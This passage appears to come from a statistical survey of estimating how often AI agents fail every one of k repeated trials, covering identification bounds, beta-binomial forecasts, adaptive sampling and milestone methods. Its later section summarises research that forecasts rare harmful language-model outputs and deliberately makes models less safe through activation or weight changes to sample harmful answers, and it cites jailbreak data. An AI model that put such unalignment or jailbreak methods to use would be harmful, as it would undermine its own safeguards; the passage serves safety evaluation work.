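Observed counts are noisy, and the interval formulas can fail when applied to them directly. Suppose evaluators try 100 items twice each and get mixed results on 60. No F gives a 60% chance of mixed results, because an item with success probability p has a 2p(1 − p) chance of them, which is at most one half. Vinayak and colleagues note that observed shares very often lie outside the set that any F could produce. Singh and Singh recommend computing the identified interval for every count distribution that is statistically compatible with the data and combining these intervals, but they haven't done this.

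They do provide a simpler bound that is valid for any number of randomly drawn items. Let X = (1 − p)^n be the chance that an item fails all n trials. Then R(n) = E[X], and for k ≥ n, R(k) = E[X^(k/n)]. Since X is at most 1, raising it to a power of 1 or more can't increase it, so R(k) ≤ R(n). By Jensen's inequality, R(k) is also at least R(n)^(k/n). R(n) is the chance that an item has no successes, so the observed share of such items gives a confidence interval from a to b. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid for any sample size. Therefore

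a^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ b

with at least the same confidence.

Suppose that 25 out of 500 items have no successes in 20 trials. The observed share is 5%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 3.3% to 7.3%. For k = 40, the lower bound is 0.0326², so R(40) lies between 0.1% and 7.3%. For k = 100, the lower bound is 0.0326^5, so R(100) lies between 4 × 10^−8 and 7.3%. At the upper end, every item that failed all its trials has p = 0. At the lower end, every item has p = 0.16, and the 25 items failed all 20 trials by chance.

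The bound is this wide because it uses only the number of items with no successes. Simulations by Singh and Singh show the same weakness. For the smaller model on MATH with 128 problems and n = 16, the typical interval for R(1,000) was 10^−38 to 42%, compared with an identified interval of 0.09% to 16.8% from noise-free counts.

In the worked example, the rest of the counts can rule out the lower end at once. If the agent's average success is 65%, for instance, p can't be 0.16 on every item. The items with exactly one success are particularly informative. The ratio R(k+1)/R(k) is the chance that the next trial fails on an item that has failed k times. This chance can't fall as k grows, because each further failure shifts the weight towards harder items. Hence

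R(k) ≥ R(n) × (R(n)/R(n−1))^(k−n).

In the example with n = 2, this gives the lower end found above. Suppose 20 of the 500 items had one success in 20 trials. The estimate of R(19) counts each of them as one twentieth of an item, so it is (25 + 1)/500, and the ratio R(20)/R(19) is 25/26. R(100) is then at least 0.05 × (25/26)^80, or about 0.2%. The 25 items alone give a lower bound of 0.05^5, or about 3 × 10^−7.

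The 0.2% is an estimate of a lower bound and has no confidence guarantee. It is sensitive to noise because the ratio is raised to the 80th power: with 30 one-success items instead of 20, it would be 0.05%. The upper end is harder to tighten. If all 25 items are impossible, R(100) is at least 5%, and counts from only 500 items may not be precise enough to rule this out.

### Recovering the whole distribution

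Some statisticians have studied how accurately the whole distribution F can be estimated. They usually measure the error by the *earth mover's distance*. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, this is the smallest total of mass times distance moved that turns one pile into the other. For example, moving 10% of the items from p = 0.5 to p = 0.6 gives a distance of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The plug-in estimate uses c/n as each item's p. Even with unlimited items, its error shrinks only like 1/√n in the worst case. The histogram of observed rates is particularly misleading near zero, because it puts a share R(n) of the items at exactly 0 even if no item has p = 0. If p is uniformly distributed across items and n = 20, that share is 1/21, or 4.8%.

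Tian and colleagues improved on this by estimating the first n moments, with the same formula that evaluators use for pass^k. Their method then looks for a distribution on a fine grid of values of p whose moments match the estimates. With enough items, the error is at most about π/n. In one test, they used 25,156 airline flights with at least 50 records each. They estimated how the chance of delay varied between flights, using only 6 or 10 records per flight, and the results closely matched the distribution based on all the records.

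But "enough items" can be a very large number, because the guarantee contains a further error term that grows like 3^n and shrinks only with the square root of the number of items. For n = 20, 3^n is about 3.5 billion, so the guarantee is useless for any real benchmark. Vinayak and colleagues studied a more practical method, maximum likelihood, which picks the F that makes the observed counts most probable. They showed that with M items its error is of order 1/n when n is small compared with log M, and of order 1/√(n·log M) for larger n. No method can do better than this by more than a constant factor. They proved the second rate only for n up to roughly M^(2/9), which is 4 for a benchmark of 500 items, but they expect it to hold up to about M^(2/3), or 63.

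Adding items can't reduce the worst-case error below a certain limit. Tian and colleagues proved that for every method and any number of items, there is some F for which the expected error exceeds 1/(4n). This again follows from the identification theorem, because two distributions can share their first n moments and still be 1/(2n) apart.

An error of order 1/n is often small enough to describe the bulk of F, but too large to describe the tail of hard items. At n = 20, the limit of 1/(4n) is 0.0125. Suppose 1% of an agent's items have p = 0.01, and a change in the setup makes them all impossible. The earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, less than a hundredth of that limit, but the contribution of these items to R(1,000) rises from less than one in a million to 1%. The counts also hardly change. In a benchmark of 500 items with 20 trials each,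 the expected number of items with no successes rises by about one.

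## Extrapolating under an assumed shape of the distribution

To forecast R(k) as a single number instead of an interval when k is well above n, evaluators have to assume something about the shape of F. Kazdan and colleagues forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000 from budgets of one to a hundred attempts per problem. Their forecasts are meant for companies that serve hundreds of millions of users and for regulators who want to prevent harm. Neither can feasibly test each request as often as the public will try it.

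### What the assumption adds

Suppose evaluators know only that pass@1 is 0.6 and pass^2 is 0.45. If p follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b, these two scores determine both parameters:

a + b = (pass@1 − pass^2) / (pass^2 − (pass@1)²) = 0.15/0.09 = 5/3

a = pass@1 × (a + b) = 1,

so b is 2/3. When a = 1, the joint failure rate simplifies to R(k) = b/(b + k), and R(100) is 0.0066, or about 0.7%.

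Now suppose the agent can't solve 5% of the items at all. The other 95% must have an average success probability of 0.6/0.95 = 0.632 and a second moment of 0.45/0.95 = 0.474. A beta distribution with parameters 4/3 and 7/9 has these moments. R(100) is now 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0019, or about 0.052, almost eight times as high as before.

| Share of items with p = 0 | Beta parameters for the rest | R(3) | R(20) | R(100) |
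|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 and 2/3 | 0.182 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| 5% | 4/3 and 7/9 | 0.185 | 0.065 | 0.052 |
| 10% | 2 and 1 | 0.190 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

All three populations match both scores exactly, and a third trial per item would barely help distinguish them. The share of impossible items could be as high as 20%, if p = 0.75 on all the others.

The populations also differ in how likely an item is to keep failing. An item that has failed its first 20 trials also fails the next 80 with probability R(100)/R(20). This is about 21% in the population without impossible items and about 80% in the one where 5% of items are impossible. Every forecast for large k implies a probability that unsolved items will stay unsolved, even if nobody has stated it.

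### A straight line on log-log axes

The simplest method is to compute pass@k from the counts for k = 1, ..., n, plot it on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line by least squares and extend the line. The version that goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* fits log(−log(pass@k)) against log k, which gives the curve −log(pass@k) = a·k^(−b), where a and b are constants of the curve, not beta parameters. Under this curve, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, so the method assumes that the agent eventually solves every item. It does not treat items with no successes separately.

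In the example, pass@2 is 0.75. The line through k = 1 and k = 2 has b = 0.83 and puts R(100) at about 1.1%, somewhat above the beta forecast.

Kazdan and colleagues make four criticisms of such regressions:

- The points aren't independent, because all of them come from the same counts.
- The points aren't equally precise. For an item with p = 0.1 and ten trials, the standard error is 0.09 for pass@1 and 0.48 for pass@10. At p = 0.5 the order reverses, with 0.16 for pass@1 and 0.03 for pass@10. Ordinary least squares gives all points the same weight.
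- Some benchmarks don't follow a power law.
- Where they do, the power law may appear only at large k, as in the earlier mixture of two power laws, so a small budget can reveal the wrong exponent.

Because the points are dependent and unequally precise, the fitted line is noisier than it has to be and its usual error bars are wrong. More items would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't help if the curve bends beyond the observed range, so the last two criticisms are more serious for extrapolation.

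Kazdan and colleagues tested the method and found that its forecasts were particularly poor and often exceeded a pass rate of 1, so they capped them at 1. However, the regression formula they print relates log(pass@k) itself to log(k), and a rising line of this kind always crosses a pass rate of 1 eventually. In the example, it does so before k = 5. The curve from *Large Language Monkeys* can't exceed 1, so its forecasts may be better than the ones in this test.

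### Fitting a curve to binned success rates

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* replaces the line through aggregate scores with a fit to the distribution of p. Its fitting procedure has four steps:

1. Compute each item's observed success rate c/n.
2. Choose a family of curves. Schaeffer and colleagues use the beta family or the Kumaraswamy family, which looks similar but has a simpler formula for the share of items below a given p. They stretch or shrink the curve so that it ends at a maximum θ instead of 1, because many of their models never succeeded more than 1% or 10% of the time on any problem. To estimate θ, they multiply the highest observed rate by (n + 1)/n.
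3. Divide the range of p into bins, count the items in each bin and choose the two remaining parameters that make these numbers most probable.
4. Calculate pass@k from the fitted curve for any k.

The bins handle items with no successes. Such items have an observed rate of 0, where a beta density can be zero or infinite, so fitting the density directly to the rates fails. The method instead puts these items in a lowest bin, from 0 to 1/n, and lets the fitted curve determine how they are distributed within it. It therefore assumes that every unsolved item is solvable, with p below 1/n.

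Kazdan and colleagues object that the formula for estimating θ comes from the uniform distribution and isn't justified for a stretched beta. If the agent succeeds on some item every time, the formula gives a maximum above 1. They derived a proper likelihood for the stretched beta but found that the extra parameter didn't improve forecasts. This is probably because an ordinary beta distribution with a large second parameter also keeps nearly all items close to zero.

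Their main objection is that the widths of the bins distort the fit. In a test with 10,000 success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and 100 trials for each, the fitted curve put too much weight near zero. Treating c/n as p can cause the same error. Milletarì and Kundu point out that items with identical success probabilities can have different observed rates after a limited number of attempts. If every item has p = 0.2, for instance, 11% of items have no successes in ten trials and are wrongly placed in the bin from 0 to 0.1. With too many items in the lowest bin, the fitted tail is too heavy and the estimate of pass@k is too low at large k. Kazdan and colleagues also observed this underestimate on real data.

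Schaeffer and colleagues had tested their method on a different target, the exponent. They generated artificial data with a known exponent, kept only some of the items and trials, and compared the estimated exponents with the true one. Their method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight line's, and the line would have needed roughly a hundred to ten thousand times as many samples to match it. On real data they used all available trials for both methods and checked that the exponents agreed, which doesn't test extrapolation.

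The forecast of R(k) can also be wrong when the exponent is fairly accurate. If two forecasts agree at k = 100 but their exponents differ by 0.1, they differ by a factor of about 1.6 at k = 10,000.

### The beta-binomial likelihood

The bins are unnecessary if the model includes the trials themselves. Under the beta-binomial model, an item's p comes from a beta distribution, and its success count is then binomial. The probability of c successes in n trials is

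P(c) = C(n,c) × B(c + a, n − c + b) / B(a,b),

where B(x,y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x+y) is the beta function. Kazdan and colleagues multiply these probabilities over all items and choose the a and b that make the product largest. The forecast is then

R(k) = B(a, b + k) / B(a,b).

An item with no successes needs no special treatment. Its factor in the product is B(a, n + b)/B(a, b), which is the model's value for R(n). The method therefore allows for the chance that an item with p = 0.2 fails ten times in a row. The formula also works when items have different numbers of trials, so evaluators can give more trials to hard items.

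Like the binned fit, the model does not allow for impossible items. Kazdan and colleagues state the assumption that every p lies strictly between 0 and 1. They also discuss an artificial benchmark on which half the items have p = 0.3 and the other half are impossible, so R(k) cannot fall below 50%. With equal numbers of trials for all items and a small budget, their method overestimates pass@k there. With exactly two trials per item, unlimited items and no noise, the fit gives a = 0.7 and b = 3.97, and the forecast for R(1,000) is about 2%.

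*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, a 2026 paper on how to divide compute between training and repeated sampling, also adopts the beta assumption and makes both beta parameters depend on model size and the amount of training text. The resulting formula forecasts pass@k for models that nobody has evaluated.

### Tests against 10,000 samples per problem

Kazdan and colleagues compared the three methods on the public data from *Large Language Monkeys* and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. They fitted each method to a small part of the attempts and compared its forecasts for k between 10 and 1,000 with pass@k computed from all 10,000. The data covered competitive programming, mathematics and harmful requests, with three to six models for each. The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models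 their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the likelihood, because the beta-binomial method also used a better set of trials. Its trials were allocated adaptively to hard items, while the other two methods used equal numbers of trials. Kazdan and colleagues say they found it difficult to separate the benefit of the sampling on these datasets.

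They did separate the two on artificial data, with 64 items whose p was uniform between 0 and 1 and a total budget of 256 trials. The square root of the mean squared error gives the typical error in pass@1,000, in percentage points.

| Method | Equal trials per item | More trials on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Binned beta fit | 17 | 5 |
| Beta-binomial likelihood | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The likelihood clearly helps here, but the assumed shape was exactly right, because the uniform distribution is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1.

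An error of 0.4 points is large compared with the true R(1,000) of this population, which is only 0.1%. A forecast of 100% for pass@1,000 would have done about as well. Squared error in pass@k is a sensible measure for predicting how many problems an agent will solve, but a poor one for predicting joint failure, where the difference between 0.1% and 0.001% matters but barely changes pass@k.

Tests within the observed range also give good results. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) used a beta-binomial model to predict the share of coding problems that a language model solves in all five runs. Across 16 models, the average error was 2.3 percentage points when the spread of p was estimated from two of the runs, 1.5 from three, and 1.0 from all five. Raising the average success rate to the fifth power was off by about 34 points. The runs used for the fit were among the five being predicted,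 so these errors are somewhat lower than they would be on new runs. Fitting to all five runs leaves out no trials, so the remaining 1.0-point error comes from the assumed beta shape. These figures are also for pass^5, which the hard-item tail barely affects.

### Priors learned from the whole benchmark

*Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses a Bayesian version of the method, *empirical Bayes*, to make forecasts for the particular items tested. The analyst estimates a distribution of p from the counts of all items, then uses it as the prior for each item and updates it with that item's own trials. Unlike scorio's default prior, this prior depends on the results for the other items.

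With a beta prior, an item with c successes in n trials has an updated beta distribution with parameters a + c and b + n − c. The chance that k fresh trials on it all fail is

B(a + c, b + n − c + k) / B(a + c, b + n − c).

Averaging this over the items gives the forecast for the benchmark. An item that was never solved in n trials has an expected p of about a/(a + b + n), so failures look more like bad luck on a benchmark full of easy items. With a = 1 and b = 2/3, as in the example, an item that failed all 20 trials has an expected p of 0.046.

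Verine and colleagues also use priors with *zero inflation*, in which a share w of items has p exactly 0. The joint failure rate is then

R(k) = w + (1 − w) × B(a, b + k) / B(a,b),

as in the table for the two-score example. On the programming benchmarks CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval, they found the extra share particularly informative in a setting with many items at or near zero. Their abstract gives no error figures, so it doesn't establish how much more accurate the forecasts are than those of Kazdan and colleagues. Kazdan and colleagues tried a beta distribution with a lump at p = 0 as well, but left it out of their main method.

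The hierarchical approach makes good use of few trials because items share information, but its forecast for an unsolved item still depends on the prior. Verine and colleagues derive a score from the beta-binomial model to indicate whether further sampling is likely to help, and they similarly caution that its interpretation depends on how well the fitted prior approximates the true distribution.

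### Where the beta shape misses

Singh and Singh tested how large the error is when only the assumed shape is wrong, using the four cases for which they had computed identified intervals. They fitted the beta-binomial model to the noise-free count distribution for 64 trials per item and used it to predict R(1,000).

Singh and Singh needed a reference value, and that value depends on how one treats problems with no successes in 10,000 samples. Raw success rates treat these problems as impossible, so for this test they used Jeffreys smoothing, which sets each rate to (c + ½)/10,001, where c is the number of successes. A problem never solved then has p = 0.00005 and still fails all of 1,000 trials about 95% of the time. To get a range, they drew each problem's p repeatedly from a beta distribution with parameters c + ½ and 10,000 − c + ½, and kept the middle 95% of the resulting R(1,000) values.

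| Benchmark and model | Reference R(1,000), with 95% range | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B model | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) | 8.7% |
| MATH, 70B model | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 4.3% |
| CodeContests, 70B model | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |
| GSM8K, 70B model | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |

In the first three rows, the forecast is 4.5% to 29% above the upper end of the range. These forecasts are too pessimistic but still useful for many purposes. On GSM8K, the forecast is too low: the lower end of the range is more than 85 times the forecast, and the middle is about 200 times the forecast.

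The GSM8K result comes from a single problem, the one with 13 successes in 10,000 samples. It makes up 0.8% of the benchmark and fails a thousand trials in a row about 27% of the time, which gives an R(1,000) of 0.21%. The other 126 problems, all much easier, largely determine the beta distribution's two parameters. The fitted density falls almost to zero near p = 0, and one problem out of 127 has too little influence on the likelihood to raise it.

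Smoothing hardly matters for this problem, since 13 and 13.5 successes give nearly the same p. The reference range is wide because even 10,000 samples give only an imprecise estimate of the success probability of one very hard problem. Smoothing matters much more for CodeContests, where most problems had no successes. The close agreement between the forecast of 72.3% and the raw reference of 71.3% comes partly from counting unsolved problems as impossible.

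The GSM8K forecast would look like the best of the four by the measure Kazdan and colleagues used. Its pass@1,000 of 99.999% is 0.2 percentage points above the reference of 99.79%, while the error for the smaller model on MATH is 2 points. The two papers' results are compatible because a beta-binomial forecast can predict the number of solved problems well and still be wrong by two orders of magnitude about how often every attempt fails.

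More trials per item don't necessarily improve a forecast that assumes the wrong shape. Singh and Singh note that the identified interval can shrink faster than the model's error. At n = 64 the MATH intervals are only 3% to 4% wide, so the counts alone determine R(1,000) better than a beta model whose forecast is a third too high. An error that large means that no beta distribution fits those counts well.

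### What a successful forecast supports

Despite these misses, there is a good case for parametric forecasts. An identified interval that runs from nearly 0 to 17%, as for the smaller MATH model at n = 16, is too wide to help anyone make a decision. It allows for populations that few people would consider realistic, such as one where all the unsolved items have the same p. A smooth curve is often a reasonable description of a large and varied benchmark, and the tests show that it can extrapolate well from a few dozen trials per item. An analyst who refuses to forecast may leave the decision to someone who raises average failure to the k-th power, which usually gives a far worse forecast.

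The objection is that the forecast's tail comes from the model. In a beta distribution the exponent α equals the parameter a, and items of every difficulty influence the estimate of a. The fit can therefore give a precise exponent even when no item has p near 1/k. An error bar calculated within the model covers uncertainty about a and b but not about the choice of a beta distribution. Singh and Singh accept that such forecasts can be scientifically useful, and regard accurate predictions as evidence for the forecast rather than as a measurement of the tail.

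Evidence of this kind supports forecasts for similar benchmarks within the tested range of k. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that companies need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude above 10,000. They couldn't test the method at those values because their own data can't resolve success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000. They add that fitting a power law may become more workable for companies that can afford far more samples.

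### Checks before using a forecast

We can test the assumed shape by holding out trials. We fit the model to a few trials per item, forecast R(k) for a k that the full data cover, and compare the forecast with the direct estimate. In the two-score example, with 500 items and 20 trials each, about 16 items would remain unsolved if none were impossible and about 32 if 5% were, a difference large enough to detect. The comparison should use R(k) or the number of unsolved items, because pass@k hides relative errors in the tail.

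Published scores sometimes allow a rough version of this check. A beta distribution with parameters of about 0.66 and 0.35 matches GPT-5.4's Thinkingbox scores, a pass@1 of 65.4% and a pass^20 of 25.2%. Under this distribution, about 27 of the 507 items would have no successes in 20 trials, but GPT-5.4 had 45. A beta model chosen this way already underestimates how often all trials fail at k = 20, and there is no reason to trust it at k = 100.

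Comparing fitted shapes is a better check on the extrapolation when the shapes differ near zero. Agreement between a beta fit and a Kumaraswamy fit is weak support, since both have a power-law tail there, and in the two-score example the two families give exactly the same distribution. A better test is to fit a mixture of two beta distributions, or a beta distribution plus a small group of items with its own p. The latter could have described the hard GSM8K problem. If several shapes fit the counts about equally well but give different values of R(k), the spread of their forecasts is more informative than the error bar of any one forecast.

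The beta distribution can be combined with a share of impossible items, which have p = 0. For GPT-5.4, a share of about 6% matches the average, the number of items always solved and the number never solved. The forecast for R(100) then rises from about 2% to about 7%. The counts don't establish that these items are impossible. Items with p = 0.0001 would fit almost as well, and so would faulty graders or system errors that the benchmark counts as failures. Whether p is 0 or 0.0001 hardly matters at k = 100, but at k = 100,000 the agent would almost certainly have solved the items with p = 0.0001. Showing forecasts for several shares, including zero, is therefore better than reporting only the best-fitting one.

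Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates, bounds and forecasts separately, with the held-out accuracy of every forecast. For GPT-5.4, the direct estimate of R(20) is 8.9%. The bound based only on the number of unsolved items puts R(100) between about 0.0001% and 12%. The forecasts for R(100) are about 2% under a beta distribution and about 7% if some items are impossible.

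## Choosing items and trials to measure the hard items

The two forecasts of R(100) for GPT-5.4 differ by a factor of more than three because both use only 20 trials per item. Evaluators could estimate R(100) directly with at most 3,600 more trials. R(100) is the chance that an item's first 100 trials all fail, so they can skip every Thinkingbox item that has already had a success and run up to 80 more trials on each of the 45 that haven't. Running 80 more trials on all 507 items would give the same estimate but take 40,560 trials.

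### More items or more trials per item

Suppose evaluators can run 10,000 trials and want to know whether some items are impossible for an agent. They know that pass@1 is 0.6 and pass^2 is 0.45. As the previous section showed, these scores fit both a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 2/3 and a population in which 5% of items are impossible. The table gives the expected number of items without a success in each case.

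| Design | No impossible items | 5% impossible items |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 items, 2 trials each | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 500 items, 20 trials each | 16 | 32 |
| 100 items, 100 trials each | 0.7 | 5 |
| 10 items, 1,000 trials each | 0.007 | 0.5 |

Two trials per item can't separate the two cases, however many items there are, because both populations have the same first two moments. The last design runs a thousand trials on each of ten items, which would show quite clearly if an item were impossible, but there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is.

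Both middle designs can detect the difference. With 100 trials per item, evaluators can also estimate R(100) directly, though with a standard error of about 2 percentage points if the true value is 5%. Many items with a few trials each are better for estimating average success or pass^2.

Even 20 trials barely distinguish an impossible item from one with p well below 1/20. An impossible item is only 1.02 times as likely to fail all 20 trials as an item with p = 0.001, but at k = 1,000 their pass@k values are 0 and about 0.63.

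Several hard items together can be more informative than any one of them. Suppose that evaluators run 80 fresh trials on each of GPT-5.4's 45 unsolved items and all 3,600 fail. If the average success probability of these items is m, the probability of this result is at most e^(−3,600m), so m is at most 3/3,600, or about 0.08%, at the 95% level. By Jensen's inequality, the average chance that 1,000 trials on one of these items all fail is then at least (1 − 0.00083)^1,000, or 43%. Even if every other item always produced a success, R(1,000) on these 507 items would be at least 3.9%.

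This bound holds for any shape of F, but it requires fresh trials. The first 20 failures don't count towards it because evaluators used them to pick these items.

### Concentrating trials on unsolved items

Kazdan and colleagues, whose beta-binomial forecasts the previous section described, choose each trial according to the results so far. Their rule has three steps:

1. Find the items with the fewest successes.
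2. Among these, keep the ones with the fewest trials.
3. Pick one of the remaining items at random and run one trial on it.

No item has a success at the start, so every item gets one trial. The items that fail get a second trial, those that fail again get a third, and so on until every item has succeeded once. Trials then go toward second successes, starting with the items that needed the fewest trials for their first. If one item is impossible, this second stage never begins, and the rest of the budget goes to the unsolved items.

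These rounds use few trials per item because most items drop out early. As in the earlier sum for the average number of trials until the first success, r rounds take an average of R(0) + R(1) + ... + R(r−1) trials per item. For the beta population in the table, 100 rounds take about 4 trials per item instead of 100. With 5% impossible items, they take about 7.6. A budget of 10,000 trials is therefore enough to run 100 rounds on about 2,500 items without the impossible items, or about 1,300 with them. This design is much better than any in the table because the expected numbers of unsolved items are 17 and 68, respectively.

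Stopping at the first success provides little information about pass^k. A sensible compromise is to run, say, ten trials on every item and then continue only with the unsolved ones. The first ten trials give both curves up to k = 10, and the later trials extend R(k).

#### The ideal allocation

Kazdan and colleagues justify the focus on hard items by calculating how someone who already knew every p would divide the trials. They consider the plug-in estimate of joint failure, (1 − c/n)^k. For large n, its variance on an item is approximately k²·p(1 − p)^(2k−1)/n. Minimising the sum of these variances for a fixed total number of trials gives each item a number of trials proportional to

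√(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)).

This expression is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, an item with p = 0.0005 gets the most trials. An item with p = 0.01 gets about 1/3,000 as many, since 1,000 trials will almost certainly include at least one success. An item with p = 0.00001 gets about a quarter of the maximum, and an impossible item gets none.

Evaluators cannot follow this allocation exactly, because it requires the probabilities they want to estimate. The variance formula also assumes that each item has many successes, which takes many thousands of trials at p = 0.0005. The adaptive rule differs from the ideal on impossible items, giving them as many trials as it can. This difference is reasonable because evaluators don't know which items are impossible. On a set of harmful requests, the rule's allocation was much closer to the ideal than an equal division was.

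#### Where adaptive sampling helps

Adaptive sampling helps most when a benchmark has many easy items and a few very hard ones. It does well, for example, in a synthetic test where one problem had p = 0.0001 and all the others had p between 0.1 and 0.3. If such a test had 64 items and 1,000 trials, the rule would use about 350 trials to get first successes on the 63 easier items, leaving about 650 for the hard one. Dividing the trials equally would give the hard item only about 16.

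Adaptive sampling also corrected the overestimate on the artificial benchmark where half the items are impossible, and its forecast of pass@1,000 quickly approached the correct 50%. Kazdan and colleagues found little or no benefit when most items are hard and the rule has few trials to reallocate.

#### Unequal numbers of trials

Under adaptive sampling, formulas that treat c/n as p, or that assume evaluators fixed n in advance, give wrong results. Suppose an item has p = 0.5 and its trials stop at the first success. Its observed success rate is 1 if the first trial succeeds, 1/2 if the second is the first to succeed, and so on. The expected value of this rate is about 0.69, not 0.5.

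The beta-binomial likelihood still works when trials are chosen adaptively. The rule chooses each trial only from earlier outcomes, so the probability of its choices doesn't depend on the beta parameters. That probability is a constant factor in the likelihood and doesn't change which parameters fit best. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that if the success probabilities don't follow a beta distribution, their forecast may differ from the true pass@k even with unlimited trials.

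### Reset-and-Discard

To solve as many items as possible, *More Bang for the Buck* uses a procedure called Reset-and-Discard, which permanently drops each item after its first success. Its rounds are the same as those of Kazdan and colleagues' rule until every item has succeeded. The number of items solved in each round also gives an estimate of the tail exponent.

Under a beta distribution with parameters a and b, items that have failed r times have an average p of a/(a + b + r), as in the empirical Bayes update, so the next round solves about that share of them. Turning this fraction upside down gives

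unsolved items / newly solved items ≈ (a + b + r)/a.

Plotted against r, this is a straight line with slope 1/a, where a is the tail exponent. If F isn't a beta distribution but has a power-law tail, the plot still approaches such a line after enough rounds.

For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the slope over the first 15 rounds gave an exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01, and the pass@k curve at large k also gave 0.34. Both figures come from the same 100 recorded attempts per problem, so their agreement is only a check on the method. The ±0.01 probably doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 164 problems. Two stronger models solved almost all the problems within a few rounds, which left too few for an estimate.

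Impossible items make the exponent look too small here too. In the population with 5% impossible items, the ratio rises from about 22 at round 10 to 74 at round 20. A straight line through these two points gives an exponent of 0.2, although the solvable items have an exponent of 4/3. If the plot bends upwards, some of the remaining items may be impossible.

### Estimating a small p without waiting for a success

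All these designs require observed successes, and each success takes about 1/p trials. Researchers who study rare harmful outputs have found ways to avoid running that many trials. In their work, a "success" is a harmful output, so a small p is desirable.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to predict whether a model that behaves well on a few hundred test queries will misbehave on some of the many more it receives after release. For most experiments, they chose one specific harmful answer per topic and calculated its probability directly. Multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer without any sampling. Their forecast then takes three steps:

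1. Convert each query's probability q into a score, −log(−log q), which rises with q.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries at or above each score.
3. Extend the line to the share 1/N, which gives the probability to expect for the worst of N queries.

The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and for some measures they covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test set. For the worst query, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A log-normal model fitted to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude.

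The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For the average error to be 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast based on ten queries is sensitive to which queries are in the test set. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries after release, which an attacker who adapts to the model won't do.

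The method extrapolates to more queries rather than more trials on one query, but its straight line corresponds to the hard-item tail when the behaviour of interest is an agent's failure, so that q = 1 − p. For small p, −log(1 − p) is approximately p, so the score is approximately −log p. The straight line then means that the share of items with success probability below x is proportional to a power of x, which is the tail F([0,x]) ≈ Cx^α.

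Evaluators can't apply the method directly to agents, though. The ten hardest items usually have no successes, and an observed p of 0 gives an infinite score. An agent can also complete a task in many ways, so evaluators can infer very little about p from the probability of one particular solution.

#### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from an altered model that produces the rare behaviour more often, then corrects for the change by weighting each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer gets a weight of 1/1000.

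In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made models less safe by shifting their internal activations. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights instead and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They tested the method on two small models because checking such estimates takes an enormous number of samples. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth on average.

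In principle, evaluators could estimate how often an agent would complete a hard task by running a better agent and weighting each run by how likely the original is to produce it, relative to the better agent. In practice, each weight is a product of probability ratios for all the tokens in the run, so small differences at each token multiply into huge ones over thousands of tokens. If the better agent rarely uses a method by which the original sometimes succeeds, the estimate will usually be too low. The calculation also requires token probabilities, which outside evaluators often can't get.

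### Milestones and expert help

A tiny probability can be easier to estimate as a product of moderate ones. *SCARCE* (2026) uses subset simulation, a technique from engineering, to do this for rare failures of language models. Phuong and colleagues proposed a simpler version for agents in 2024. They divided a task into milestones, started the agent at each one as if it had completed all the earlier steps, and multiplied the success rates.

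Suppose a task has four milestones, each with a success probability of 0.1. The agent completes the whole task with p = 0.0001, so 400 full trials have a 4% chance of producing at least one success. With 100 trials at each milestone, the product of the four estimated success rates has a standard error of about 0.00006, which is small enough for evaluators to learn roughly the right order of magnitude.

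If the agent never got past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had an expert choose among several continuations the agent proposed. The more help the agent needed, the lower its estimated chance of success. This method counts even a trivial step as at least one bit of help, and each bit halves the estimate.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that both methods are biased. Milestones reduce the variance but underestimate the success rate on many realistic tasks, because the product leaves out routes that skip a milestone or reach the milestones in a different order. Expert help led to even larger underestimates, on all the tasks tested. For joint failure, underestimating p makes the hard-item tail look heavier than it is.

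*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what evaluators can conclude when every milestone trial fails. It reanalyses a task from the 2024 study in which the agent failed all ten trials at each of four milestones. If the agent can complete the task only by passing all four milestones, the 40 failures give a 97.5% upper confidence bound on p of 0.088^4, or about 0.006%. Forty failed trials of the whole task would give a bound of 8.8%.

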